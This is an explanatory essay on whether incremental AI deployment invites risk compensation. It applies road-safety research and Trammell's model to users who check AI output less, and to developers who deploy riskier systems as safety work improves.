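# Does incremental AI deployment invite risk compensation by users and institutions?

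## What is risk compensation, and how could it arise with AI?

Risk compensation is the tendency of people to take more risk after something they use becomes safer, so that they lose part or all of the safety gain. Under this hypothesis, as James Hedlund described it in a 2000 lecture on injury prevention, people "use up" the added safety through riskier actions. Suppose a firm's staff use an AI tool to draft replies to customers. One draft in ten contains a mistake, and the staff read every draft closely. Then the supplier releases a version that makes half as many mistakes. The staff notice, and over the following weeks begin to skim the drafts and send some unread. Customers may then receive as many wrong replies as before, even though the tool has improved.

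The idea of risk compensation developed in research on road safety. Economists call it the Peltzman effect, after Sam Peltzman, whose disputed 1975 study concluded that safety rules for American cars had not reduced road deaths.

Risk compensation bears on AI because developers release their systems in steps. Incremental deployment means releasing a series of modest improvements and learning from the use of each. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, calls this iterative deployment. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI says it wants to learn about misuse from real use, give society time to adapt and put the benefits into people's hands. It at first held back GPT-2, an early language model, when it expected advanced AI to arrive in one sudden jump. It now expects gradual progress, in which "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Adaptation is therefore part of the case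 for releasing in steps, but people can also adapt by taking less care, as when staff stop reading AI-written drafts.

### How much of the gain can changed behaviour cancel?

A short formula keeps the possible changes apart. Expected harm is

H = N × p × (1 − c) × L

where N is the number of uses, p the tool's error rate, c the share of errors that people catch by checking, and L the loss from each error that gets through. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on human review of AI output, counts undetected errors in almost the same way: volume, times the error rate, times the share that reviewers miss. Multiplying by L turns that count into a loss.

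Suppose the firm sends 1,000 replies a month, and harm is measured by the number of wrong replies that reach customers. At an error rate of 10%, the tool makes 100 mistakes. If the staff catch 80% of them, 20 get through. The new version cuts the error rate to 5%, so if the staff still caught 80%, only 10 would get through. If they relax and catch only 70%, 15 get through. If they catch 60%, 20 get through, the same number as with the old version.

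The offset share is the percentage of the expected fall in harm that changed behaviour cancels. It equals the actual harm minus the harm expected with unchanged behaviour, divided by the expected fall. At 70% checking, it is (15 − 10) ÷ (20 − 10), or 50%, and at 60% checking it is 100%. An offset share above 100% means the improvement has left people worse off than before.

This measure has a precedent in traffic research. Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, wrote the actual change in safety as (1 + f) times the change that engineers would expect if nobody altered their behaviour, so the offset share is −f. Evans preferred the neutral name "human behavior feedback" to "risk compensation", partly because the older term suggests that researchers already know the mechanism, and partly because the literature reported a wider range of responses than the term covers.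 Some pointed towards a positive f, and so a negative offset share, where people become more careful and harm falls by more than the engineers expected.

How much checking must decline to cancel a drop in the error rate depends on how good the checking was to begin with. If the error rate halves, harm returns to its old level once people miss twice the share of errors they used to. Staff who caught 80% of errors would cancel the gain by falling to 60%, which a manager might well notice, but staff who caught 95% would cancel it by falling only to 90%. Careful institutions therefore have less room to relax than careless ones, at least in proportion to the harm they started with.

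A firm may also find the loss hard to see because, as Naito points out, institutions observe and respond to only the errors that reviewers detect. In the example, the staff caught 80 mistakes a month with the old tool. With the new tool and checking at 60%, they catch 30. Logged mistakes fall by more than half, but customers receive as many wrong replies as before.

### More uses, less checking, higher stakes

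Skimming lowers c, but people can also offset a safety gain by raising N or L. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011) illustrates a rise in N with an imaginary "safer cigarette" that causes half as many deaths per cigarette smoked. Smokers respond by smoking twice as many, so the risk to each smoker stays the same. Fewer of them quit and some non-smokers start, so deaths from smoking rise across the population. Similarly, the firm could use the tool for twice as many replies, or give it to departments that had thought it too unreliable.

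Raising L means moving to tasks where a mistake does more harm. The firm might let the tool answer questions about refunds, and later about legal claims. *Behavioural adaptation and acceptance* lists similarly varied responses by drivers to safety systems: extra car trips, driving by less qualified people, driving on slippery roads and following the car ahead more closely. The slippery road example shows that p depends on the task as well as the tool, so a firm that gives a better tool harder work may also push the error rate back up.

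The table works through several responses to the same improvement.

| Case | Uses (N) | Error rate (p) | Share caught (c) | Loss per error (L) | Harm (H) | Offset share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old tool | 1,000 | 10% | 80% | 1 | 20 | – |
| New tool, same behaviour | 1,000 | 5% | 80% | 1 | 10 | 0% |
| Less checking | 1,000 | 5% | 70% | 1 | 15 | 50% |
| Much less checking | 1,000 | 5% | 60% | 1 | 20 | 100% |
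| Twice the uses | 2,000 | 5% | 80% | 1 | 20 | 100% |
| Tasks with twice the stakes | 1,000 | 5% | 80% | 2 | 20 | 100% |
| A little of everything | 1,200 | 5% | 75% | 1.2 | 18 | 80% |
| Twice the uses, no extra time to check | 2,000 | 5% | 40% | 1 | 60 | 500% |

The effects of small changes multiply. If the firm uses the AI 20% more often, has 20% more at stake each time, and lets checking fall by five percentage points, it loses 80% of the gain, although each change alone would have cancelled at most 25%.

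The last row shows how one response can lead to another. The staff still catch 80% of the errors in the replies they review, but they have time to review only half of the replies, so the share of all errors they catch falls to 40% and harm triples. Naito focuses on this shortage of review time, arguing that review capacity grows slowly while AI lets the volume of material grow fast. He cites evidence that patent examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours per application searched less and granted more patents, with lower average validity. If volume grows faster than the error rate falls, failures increase even though each output has become more reliable.

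People may have acted reasonably even when the offset share is 100%. In the row with twice the uses, the firm answers twice as many customers with the same total of 20 wrong replies, so each customer faces half the old risk. Checking also takes time, and H doesn't count what the staff do with the hours they save. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model workers who divide limited effort among projects and spend less on each as the AI improves. The combined output of people and machine still rises if the workers judge the AI accurately. But if they overrate it, they withdraw too much effort, and a better AI can produce worse results over some range. One of their examples is a lawyer who drafts arguments with AI and must still verify the citations.

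H is also an average, so it gives a thousand small losses the same weight as one loss a thousand times as large. For some uses of AI, the single large loss deserves separate attention.

### What risk compensation is not

Several related terms describe outwardly similar behaviour. The broadest is behavioural adaptation, which covers any change in behaviour that follows a safety measure, including becoming more careful. Vrolix (2006), in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, notes that researchers have mostly studied the harmful changes, which helps explain why many writers use "behavioural adaptation" and "risk compensation" interchangeably.

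Risk homeostasis is a much stronger claim. Wilde (1982), in *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis*, argued that the accident rate ultimately depends only on how much risk a population is willing to accept. In this theory, people adjust their behaviour until the risk they perceive matches the risk they accept. The ILO Encyclopaedia compares the process to a thermostat, with a safety device changing the temperature for a while but not the setting. Vrolix notes that Peltzman's theory does not predict how large the offset will be, while Wilde's predicts that it will be virtually complete. Wilde's claim concerns accidents per hour or per head of population, not per kilometre, so it can still hold if roads become safer per kilometre but everybody drives further.

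People can take more risk when they feel safer without returning to a fixed level of risk. Aranguren, Cartaud and colleagues (2023) tested this during the COVID-19 pandemic in *People interact closer when a face mask is worn*. In more than 4,500 encounters on the streets of Paris, an experimenter with or without a mask asked pedestrians for directions. Pedestrians stood one to four centimetres closer when the experimenter wore a mask, and a virtual-reality experiment linked the shorter distance to a belief that the mask lowered the risk. Even when the researchers assumed that people stood 15 centimetres closer and that a mask only halved the chance of infection, the shorter distance offset only part of the mask's protection.

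Moral hazard starts from a change in who pays for a loss. An insured driver may take less care because the insurer covers part of the loss and cannot watch the driver, although the car and the road are no safer. Similarly, if an AI supplier promised to reimburse a firm for every mistake its tool made, the firm's staff might check the tool's work less even though the tool had not improved. *Ethical Challenges and Opportunities Associated With the Ability to Perform Medical Screening* treats moral hazard as another name for risk compensation, but its example is clearly risk compensation. People who believe that a search engine is screening their queries for signs of disease may put off seeing a doctor.

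Automation complacency is reduced watchfulness over a machine that usually works, and it can occur without anyone deciding to check less. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that it occurs when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. An employee who has weighed the new error rate and chosen to skim drafts is compensating, while a colleague who means to read every draft but keeps answering the telephone is complacent. Both behaviours lower c, and a record of missed errors would not show which one was responsible.

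People may also lose the skill to check AI output. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) summarizes Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) as finding that automation leaves people to watch for the unexpected while degrading their ability to do so. Telling staff to read more carefully might help if they had chosen to skim, but it would do little if they no longer know what a correct reply looks like.

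Overreliance means accepting a system's output more often than its accuracy warrants. Risk compensation can occur without overreliance if staff correctly judge how much a system has improved and check its output less as a result.

### A better system or a more familiar one

People may relax around an AI system because it has improved or because they have grown used to it. Discussions of AI often treat these as the same thing, but the second is not risk compensation in the strict sense. Suppose the firm keeps the old tool, with its 10% error rate, and after six uneventful months the staff catch 60% of the mistakes, down from 80%. Harm doubles from 20 to 40, but the offset share is undefined because there was no safety gain to offset.

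Accidents can rise as people get used to a risk, even when what they learn about it is true. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967, road deaths and injuries fell sharply at once, then returned to their earlier levels over about a year. According to Vrolix, drivers felt more at risk and drove very carefully, then stopped doing so as they got used to the new rule.

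Early figures on AI agents, systems that take actions such as running code, point to both triggers. Anthropic, the developer of the coding agent Claude Code, measured how long the agent worked before handing back to the user. The longest stretches, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The rise was smooth across model releases, whereas better models alone should have produced jumps, and Anthropic suggests growing trust among heavy users as one of several causes. But *AI Agent Autonomy* (jellyfishresearch), a software vendor's analysis, found that the same measure held steady under one Claude model, then spiked above 150 minutes when users adopted the next. That looks more like a response to improvement, but the figure later settled near 90 minutes, within the older model's range, so novelty may explain part of the spike.

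Longer runs do not establish that c has fallen, either. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users lean towards auto-approve, a setting that lets the agent act without asking about each step, but also interrupt the agent more often, so they may have changed their method of supervision as much as how closely they supervise.

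*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that search engines are a weak precedent for expecting users to learn when to trust agents. A search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan that is already under way. This argument is stronger for long tasks with many steps than for the firm's draft replies, which a person can still read in full.

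### Who responds, and who bears the harm

Institutions can respond as well as individual users. The firm that deploys the tool can drop a second reviewer, expect more replies from each employee, or turn on auto-approve for everyone. A developer that has made its model more reliable may feel able to release a more capable one, or to sell the existing one for riskier work. Governments can postpone rules, or write rules that rely on checks that no longer happen. Naito notes that Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems, presupposes that reviewers can scrutinise what they approve.

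These parties also react to one another. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a regulator that sets a minimum safety standard, a developer that then chooses how safe and how capable to make a general-purpose system, and specialist firms that adapt it for particular uses. In this model, weak rules that bind only the specialists can backfire, while suitable standards for both the developer and the specialists improve both safety and performance. A study of end users alone would miss these responses.

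The extra risk often harms people other than those who take it. Peltzman reported that deaths shifted from car drivers to pedestrians, who gained nothing from a padded dashboard. In the firm, the staff who skim save time, the employer gets more replies for the same wages, and the customer receives the wrong answer without being able to see how carefully anyone read it. The firm may have to pay for the mistake if it comes to light. Otherwise the customer, who had no say over N or c, bears all of L.

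## When does it make sense to trade a safety gain for more risk?

After a safety improvement, people can behave as before and face less risk, or they can use some of the improvement to get something else they want, such as a faster journey. Sam Peltzman built his theory of driving on this choice. He argued that drivers weigh the chance of dying in a crash against "driving intensity", his name for speed, thrills and whatever else they gain by taking less care. LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation*, a chapter of an economics textbook, quotes his premise: "More speed, thrills, etc., can be obtained only by forgoing some safety." A safer car makes this trade more attractive because going faster adds less risk than before. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, Peltzman (1975) argued that safety rules had lowered the real cost of an accident and that drivers had responded by taking more risk.

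Drivers weigh safety against speed, though few would describe themselves as doing so. Even where the police rarely enforce the limit, almost nobody drives as fast as the car can go, and most people slow down in fog. Yet some motorists say they never consciously make such a trade, according to the National Academies' *Trade-Off Decisions in Selecting Driving Speeds*, an appendix to a report on speed limits. The appendix suggests that drivers rely on rules of thumb from past experience and think about the trade-off only in unfamiliar conditions. LibreTexts repeats a proposal by the economist Armen Alchian to mount a spear on every steering wheel, pointing at the driver's heart. People would surely follow the car ahead less closely. The example shows the direction of the response to a very large change in danger, but it is little help in predicting how drivers respond to an airbag.

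### Why Peltzman's theory gives no figure

LibreTexts turns the idea into a small model in which intensity equals the car's safety level multiplied by the risk the driver accepts. The driver wants as much intensity and as little risk as possible, and picks the risk r that makes (1 − r) × intensity as large as possible. With a safety level of 1, the best choice is a risk of 50% and an intensity of 0.5. (The textbook uses absurdly high risks to make its graphs readable.)

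Now the safety level doubles to 2. If the driver kept driving at an intensity of 0.5, the risk would halve to 25%. But the driver now maximises (1 − r) × 2r, which is still largest when r is 50%. So intensity doubles to 1, risk stays at 50%, and the offset share is 100%.

Two effects cancel here. Each increase in intensity now adds less risk, so the driver chooses more intensity and accepts the extra risk. The driver is also better off overall, and people who are better off generally want to use part of the gain for more safety. These effects need not be equal. Suppose the same driver gains nothing from an intensity above 0.75, perhaps because traffic lights would waste any further time saved. The risk then falls to 37.5%, and the offset share is 50%.

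LibreTexts concludes that theory alone cannot determine how large the offset is. Peltzman's finding of a nearly complete offset was a statistical estimate. In a 2016 Chicago Booth Review interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he said that his critics accept the basic theory and that the continuing debate is about how large the response is in particular cases.

### Why Wilde's theory predicts a full offset

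Gerald Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis also starts from costs and benefits, but it does predict how much of a safety gain people will trade for more risk. It holds that people have a target level of risk, which depends on the expected benefits of risky behaviour (for a driver, for example, the time saved by speeding), its expected costs (fines and repair bills), the expected benefits of safe behaviour (an insurance discount for years without a claim) and its expected costs (the tedium of driving slowly). An employee who checks AI-written replies faces similar costs and benefits: the hours saved by skimming, the blame if a wrong reply gets out, a reputation for accuracy, and the boredom of close reading.

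In Wilde's account for the ILO Encyclopaedia, people's driving causes accidents, and news of those accidents changes how risky driving seems to the survivors, which changes how they drive. A safety device reduces the accidents that a given style of driving causes. Driving then seems less risky than the level people are willing to accept, so they drive faster or further until the perceived risk returns to that target. Because the target lies outside this feedback loop, on this account only changing it can lower the accident rate for good. Wilde therefore preferred measures that act on motivation, such as rewards for accident-free work, to what he called a "technological fix".

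In this theory, slow feedback only delays the loss of a safety gain. If drivers take a year to notice that roads have become safer, accidents fall for that year, but the long-run average stays at the target. Wilde allowed one exception, for people who consistently misjudge risk. They can stay above or below their target indefinitely, just as a thermometer that reads too high keeps a house too cold. This could matter for the firm in the earlier example, which sees only the errors its reviewers catch.

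The weak point in Wilde's prediction is its assumption that a safety device does not change the target level of risk. Wilde defined the target as the level at which people believe they get the most out of their travel, and a safer car can change that level. In the textbook model, the best level is 50% whatever the car, so his prediction holds exactly. But for the driver who wants an intensity of no more than 0.75, the safer car lowers the best level from 50% to 37.5%. A full offset is therefore one possible result of weighing benefits against drawbacks, and it needs separate evidence in each case.

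### Trammell's model

In *Notes on risk compensation*, the economist Philip Trammell (2024) asked what makes extra risk-taking offset a safety gain partially, completely or more than completely. His example is an AI developer whose system might cause a catastrophe that kills everyone, but the same mathematics applies to anyone who risks one fixed bad outcome for a larger good one.

Risk compensation can occur only if the developer sees other people's safety work before fixing its plans. If it fixes its plans first, extra safety work simply reduces the danger. Trammell therefore has outsiders do an amount S of safety work before the developer chooses C, a measure of how capable and widely deployed its system is. He leaves out the developer's own safety spending. The developer might cut that too, but economists call this crowding out, and Trammell wanted to isolate the effect of risk compensation.

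If the catastrophe happens, the developer gets 0. If it doesn't, the developer gets C + k, where k is how much better life without the risky system is than the catastrophe. Choosing C = 0 need not mean having no AI at all, since it stands for the most capable system that carries no risk. The chance of survival is

P = e^(−C/S)

(These capitals are separate from the error rate p and the share of errors caught, c, in the earlier formula.) Survival is certain at C = 0, becomes less likely as C rises, and for any given C above zero becomes more likely as S rises. The developer's expected payoff is the chance of survival times the payoff from surviving:

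e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

Suppose the developer raises C slightly. Its payoff from surviving grows at a proportional rate of 1/(C + k), while its chance of surviving shrinks at a proportional rate of 1/S. It gains by going further as long as 1/(C + k) is larger, and stops when the two are equal. That gives C + k = S, or

C = S − k

If S is smaller than k, the developer stays at C = 0. Otherwise, substituting the developer's chosen C into the survival formula gives P = e^(k/S − 1).

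When k = 0, life without the system is as bad for the developer as the catastrophe. P is then e^(−1), or about 0.37, for any S. Each doubling of safety work leads the developer to double C, and the offset share is 100%. This developer behaves like one of Wilde's drivers, although the model contains no built-in target.

With k = 1, the developer has something to lose, and more safety work lowers the chance of survival, P. At S = 1 the developer chooses C = 0 and survival is certain. At S = 2 it chooses C = 1, and P falls to 0.61. At S = 4 it chooses C = 3, and P falls to 0.47. If it had kept C at 1 when S rose from 2 to 4, P would have risen to 0.78, so the offset share for that step is about 178%.

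The developer with more to lose trades away more of the safety gain because k is fixed. When S doubles, the developer wants to double C + k, so C must more than double. People who like their present life avoid a very dangerous technology and start using it once safety work has made it less dangerous. A developer with a negative k, which considers life without the system worse than the catastrophe, was already taking large risks. Its chance of survival improves with safety work, from 0.22 at S = 2 to 0.29 at S = 4 when k = −1, but remains far lower than the others'.

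The exact numbers depend on the survival formula. If P were 1 − (C/S)², a developer with k = 0 would hold survival at two-thirds. Trammell shows that the general pattern requires only that a safety improvement let the developer have some multiple of its old capability at the same risk. Such an improvement lowers the risk of any given level of capability, as the safer car in the textbook lowers the risk of any given driving intensity.

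Some safety work might make a moderately capable system much safer but do little for a very capable one, which would give the developer less reason to move to the more capable one. Trammell recommends looking for this kind of work, particularly on systems that developers were going to deploy anyway.

### Why an upper limit on useful risk decides the result

So far, the developer's payoff has increased without limit as C rises. Suppose instead that the developer gains nothing from raising C above 3. With k = 1, it reaches that limit at S = 4 and has no reason to take more risk as S rises further. Survival then recovers to 0.69 at S = 8 and 0.90 at S = 30.

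| Safety work (S) | Survival, k = 0, no limit on C | Survival, k = 1, no limit on C | C chosen, k = 1, limit of 3 | Survival, k = 1, limit of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 3 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 3 | 0.69 |
| 30 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 3 | 0.90 |

The last column is U-shaped because safety work at first leads the developer to take more risks and later protects it from them. Trammell gives the example of aircraft. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, nobody would fly, and there would be fewer crashes than today. Once planes were safe enough for wide use, further safety work made each flight much safer, because passengers and airlines had little to gain from being reckless except slightly cheaper tickets and a few minutes saved by skipping the safety video.

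In this example, Trammell counts crashes for the early years but uses the chance of a crash per flight for the later ones. The number of flights also grew, so total crashes may not have fallen as steeply as the danger to each passenger. His point about limits does not depend on this, but anyone looking for a U-shape in real data would have to use one measure throughout.

Racing drivers are much further from their limit than airline pilots. Going a little faster can win a race, so the fear of crashing is often what holds them back, and Trammell expects them to trade more of any safety gain for speed. He makes a similar argument about heroin, which kills fewer people than alcohol. He thinks that if heroin became as safe as alcohol, it would probably overtake it in popularity and eventually kill more people than alcohol does now.

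The firm that drafts replies with AI could follow the same curve. With the old tool, 20 of its 1,000 monthly replies went out wrong. Suppose the staff stop reading drafts when the tool's error rate falls to 5%. Customers then receive 50 wrong replies a month. But the staff cannot check any less than that, so further improvements to the tool reduce the number of wrong replies, to 20 at an error rate of 2% and to five at 0.5%.

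This limit applies only to checking. The number of replies is also limited by how many customers write in, but the firm can still move the tool to work where mistakes do more harm. An aircraft has a fairly fixed purpose, but the owner of a general-purpose AI system can find a new use for it whenever an old one is exhausted. Trammell's recovery may therefore come sooner for an AI tool with a single job than for one that users can keep moving to more valuable and more dangerous tasks.

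Trammell acknowledges that a hard limit also makes the change too abrupt. In the model, the developer responds fully to every improvement until it reaches the limit, and then not at all. He thinks it more realistic that if a plane became 1% safer, people would fly slightly more or take slightly less care, but by less than 1%. If the benefits of extra risk taper off gradually, the share of each safety gain offset by added risk also shrinks gradually.

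### Misjudged safety and delayed responses

The developer in these examples knows exactly how dangerous its system is. Trammell also considers a developer that always believes people have done twice as much safety work as they have. With k = 1 and S = 2, this developer chooses C = 3 instead of C = 1, which lowers its chance of survival from 0.61 to 0.22. Its overconfidence makes it less safe at every level of S above one half, but further safety work still moves its chance of survival in the same direction as it does for the developer that knows the danger.

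A mistake about the size of an improvement can have a larger effect on the offset. Suppose S rises only from 2 to 2.2, but the developer believes it has doubled to 4. The developer again chooses C = 3, and its chance of survival drops from 0.61 to 0.26. If it had known the true value of S, it would have chosen C = 1.2, and its chance of survival would have been 0.58.

If the developer makes the opposite mistake and fails to notice that S has doubled to 4, C stays at 1 and survival rises to 0.78. In principle, then, a safety improvement helps most when developers don't know about it. Trammell doubts that such secrecy is practical in AI research, since a discovery about how to make systems safer achieves little unless developers know about it. A supplier could more easily improve a finished tool without telling its customers, although they might notice that it makes fewer mistakes. A reader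 of Trammell's essay suggested instead telling people when a safety measure has achieved less than they think, and Trammell agreed.

Delay also preserves part of the gain, because people need time to find out that something has become safer and to change their habits. Drivers may learn about safer cars from advertisements or from having fewer injured friends, and governments may take years to raise a speed limit. Until people adjust, the risk is lower than it was. Trammell gives this as one reason to expect that compensation is usually partial. Another is that many activities are near their limit. His argument differs from Wilde's here, because even a developer that eventually offsets the whole gain may have been safer for several years.

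Delay also makes the long-run offset hard to measure. Trammell notes that researchers who see no change in what developers deploy a month after a safety paper have learned little about how developers will eventually use the paper. Similarly, a firm that studies its staff for a few weeks after an upgrade might record an offset share near zero and wrongly expect the same over the following year.

### When nobody was holding back

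Another reader objected that the whole argument depends on "meaningful restraint", because people can only compensate for a safety gain by taking more risk if they were holding back before. The reader doubted that AI developers were holding back much out of concern for safety, and thought they might never do so. If developers are already going as fast as they can, safety work cannot make them go faster, so added risk does not offset any of its benefit. In Trammell's model, this is a developer that has reached its limit.

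The same reader accepted that safety work might backfire in a future where everyone is holding back. Even then, the greatest danger might come from whichever developer worried least and pressed ahead alone. Much technical safety research helps developers agree on how dangerous their systems are, which would make such an outlier less likely. By this argument, some safety research would be worth doing even if the offset share for a purely technical improvement exceeded 100%.

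Trammell largely agreed about the present. He wrote that there was not "a ton of restraint", so one of the main conditions for strong compensation was mostly unmet. But he saw a good chance that this would change. If a future system could bring enormous benefits if it worked but carried a large risk of disaster if it did not, its developer would have strong reasons to hold back. It would stay far below the level of capability it would choose if safety were no concern, so safety work could then lead it to increase capability. This exchange dates from 2024, and AI companies may hold back more now.

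The objection applies to users too. An employee who never read the AI's drafts cannot read them less carefully after an upgrade, so the firm keeps the whole improvement unless it also expands what the tool does. Reduced checking is therefore a risk mainly for firms that already check. Trammell also leaves out rivalry between developers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models this rivalry as a race in which each company bears only part of the danger its speed adds.

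### Who gains from the extra risk

People who change their behavior after a safety improvement could have kept behaving as before, so if they understand the risk, they presumably prefer the result. The textbook driver with the safer car faces the same 50% risk but drives twice as intensely, and by the driver's own measure is twice as well off. Crash figures don't measure that gain, so an engineer who looked only at them would conclude that the new car had failed.

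In Trammell's model with k = 1, the developer's expected payoff rises from 1.00 at S = 1 to 1.21 at S = 2 and 1.89 at S = 4, while its chance of survival falls from 1 to 0.61 and then 0.47. The developer is better off by its own measure, even though it is less likely to survive. A less extreme trade of this kind seems quite reasonable, such as using better brakes to get home sooner in the rain.

This defence depends on the same person choosing the risk and bearing it. The National Academies give harm to others as the first of three reasons for regulating drivers' speed. In Trammell's example, people outside the company may share the catastrophe without sharing the profits. Suppose one of them gets 1 from surviving and nothing from C. Their expected payoff falls from 1.00 to 0.61 and then 0.47 as the developer's rises. To be as well off at S = 2 as at S = 1, they would need a benefit worth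 about 65% of C. Whether the public gets that much from a more capable AI system depends on prices, wages and access, and can't be inferred from the developer's willingness to take the risk.

The harm to others also depends on the setting. According to the speed-limit report, it is relatively small on rural Interstate highways, where speeding drivers mostly endanger themselves. Similarly, a programmer who lets an AI agent work unsupervised on a private copy of some code mainly risks their own time, but letting it do so on a live hospital database puts patients at risk. Making the programmer's employer pay for any damage would bring the employer's interests closer to the patients', if someone could trace the damage to the agent.

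The other two reasons for regulating speed are that drivers may lack the information they need and may misjudge how speed affects the risk of a crash. The National Academies single out young and inexperienced drivers for this kind of mistake. In these cases, extra risk can leave even the person who chose it worse off. For example, the developer that mistook a rise in S from 2 to 2.2 for a doubling took more risk in exchange for a safety gain it mostly didn't receive, and its expected payoff fell from 1.21 to 1.02. If it had judged the improvement correctly, its expected payoff would have risen to 1.28.

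## Did safer cars make people drive more dangerously?

In the mid to late 1960s the US government required a set of safety features in new cars. Econlib, an economics website, lists seat belts for every occupant, an energy-absorbing steering column, a penetration-resistant windscreen, a dual braking system and a padded instrument panel. Engineering studies implied that without these devices about 20% more people would have died on American roads each year. Peltzman tested that estimate and concluded that the rules had not lowered the death rate at all.

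### Peltzman's 1975 estimate

Nobody can count the deaths that would have happened without the rules, so Peltzman had to estimate them. He fitted an equation linking annual death rates from 1947 to 1965, before the federal rules, to income, alcohol consumption, driving speed, the share of young drivers, the cost of an accident and a time trend. He then put later values of these variables into the equation to predict the death rate without regulation. The actual rate was almost the same. The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), a chapter on Peltzman's work, quotes the result he put forward "most confidently", that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate".

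Peltzman called the offset "virtually complete", but this is not quite an offset share of 100% as defined earlier, because his offset had two parts. He argued that the engineers had ignored how drivers respond to safer cars, and that some buyers would have chosen safer cars without any law. The second part reduces the law's benefit without anyone driving more dangerously, since a buyer who would have paid for seat belts anyway gains nothing from a rule that requires them.

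Within the flat total, deaths among car occupants fell, while deaths among pedestrians and motorcyclists rose, as did non-fatal accidents. Peltzman argued that better-protected drivers took more risks and hit more people. He was less sure of this explanation than of the total. He had not observed anybody driving, and in a report later in 1975 he described the evidence only as "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

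He has since become more critical of the study. In his interview with Chicago Booth Review, he called it "a primitive piece of work" and said he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in today to redo it. He also described the effect of the rules a little differently, saying they had caused more accidents but milder ones, so that driver deaths stayed the same.

### What the reanalyses found

Robertson (1977), in *A Critical Analysis of Peltzman's "The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation"*, went back to the original data and found numerous errors. Peltzman's equation failed to predict death rates even in the years before regulation, so it is a poor guide to what would have happened afterwards without regulation. Robertson also objected to Peltzman's indirect measures of some variables and to his combining different kinds of death. Combining them matters because more motorcyclists will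 die if more people take up motorcycling, however carefully everybody else drives. After allowing for the numbers of cars and motorcycles involved and dropping the doubtful measures, Robertson used the same model and found that regulation had reduced deaths and that pedestrian deaths had not changed.

Other economists also found that the rules had saved lives, though they disagreed about whether drivers had compensated. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with richer data and found little or no offset. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some, but the engineering gains appeared to "swamp" it. Rojas Castro, Delabre and Molina (2019), in *Give PrEP a chance*, a paper on drugs that prevent HIV infection, describe Peltzman's results as "proven to be erroneous".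 That seems fair for the claim that the rules saved no lives, but it is too strong for the smaller claim that drivers offset part of the gain by driving more dangerously.

Critics of Peltzman often cite the long fall in American road deaths. According to *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* (Maheshri and Winston, 2026), the death rate fell by an average of 3% a year from 1920 to 2010, which compounds to a fall of more than 90%. It has not fallen since. The trend is weak evidence about the effect of the federal rules alone, because it began more than forty years before them, and Peltzman tried to allow for this in his equation. It is a bigger problem for Wilde's risk homeostasis, since deaths per head of population also fell by more than half between the 1960s and 2012.

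### Better brakes and safer racing cars

The best experimental evidence for risk compensation comes from Munich, where researchers randomly assigned taxi drivers to cabs with or without anti-lock brakes. These brakes keep the wheels turning when the driver brakes hard, so the car can still steer, and they generally shorten the stopping distance. Random assignment avoided a problem with earlier data from German insurers, who had recorded more crashes in cars with anti-lock brakes, but perhaps only because riskier drivers were keener to buy them.

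Between 1981 and 1983, the cabs with anti-lock brakes had slightly more accidents than the cabs without them, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. They had fewer accidents of some types and more of others. In 1985 and 1986 the researchers studied the drivers' behavior, and Aschenbrenner and Biehl later described six forms of compensation, including inattention among drivers who felt safer and too much faith in the brakes under certain conditions.

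The offset was therefore about 100% in number of crashes, but probably lower in harm, since *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* notes that the crashes the brakes seem to have induced were milder than the ones they prevented. We can't calculate an exact figure because the engineering forecast was for severe crashes, which anti-lock brakes on every German car were expected to cut by 10 to 15%, while the taxi result covers crashes of all kinds.

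American crash records show similarly mixed results. In *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic*, Evans, who worked for General Motors, compared seven of the company's models that lacked anti-lock brakes in 1991 and had them as standard in 1992. In five states, the cars with anti-lock brakes had a 10% lower risk of crashing on wet roads relative to dry ones, but a 39% higher relative risk of rolling over. On wet roads they were 32% less likely to run into the car ahead and 30% more likely to be hit from behind. This last increase could occur without any risk-taking, because a car that stops sooner gives the driver behind less room. The relative risk of hitting a pedestrian fell by 22%, just short of statistical significance, whereas Peltzman's account would predict a rise.

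Some drivers may have used anti-lock brakes badly. In a British study by TRL, a transport research laboratory, women whose cars had anti-lock brakes reported more accidents than women whose cars did not, but the difference almost disappeared among those who knew most about how the system worked. Risk compensation does not obviously explain that pattern, since a driver who understands the brakes has at least as much reason to rely on them as one who does not.

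The clearest evidence of a change in behaviour comes from NASCAR, the main American stock-car racing series. Sobel and Nesbit (2007) used records of individual drivers and reported that they drove more recklessly as their cars became safer. Pope and Tollison (2010) studied a rule requiring every driver to wear a head and neck restraint. According to a passage that Econlib quotes, the rule "almost completely eliminated serious driver injury", while accidents per race increased.

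Economists usually cite the NASCAR result in support of Peltzman, and it shows that drivers respond to protection. But if serious injuries almost disappeared, the offset share for those injuries was close to 0%. The extra crashes damaged cars and may have endangered other people at the track. Racing may also be a poor guide to ordinary driving. Evans calculated that drivers in the Indianapolis 500, another American race, had died 1,400 times as often per mile as ordinary drivers, and he doubted that the two groups had the same motives.

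### Seat-belt laws

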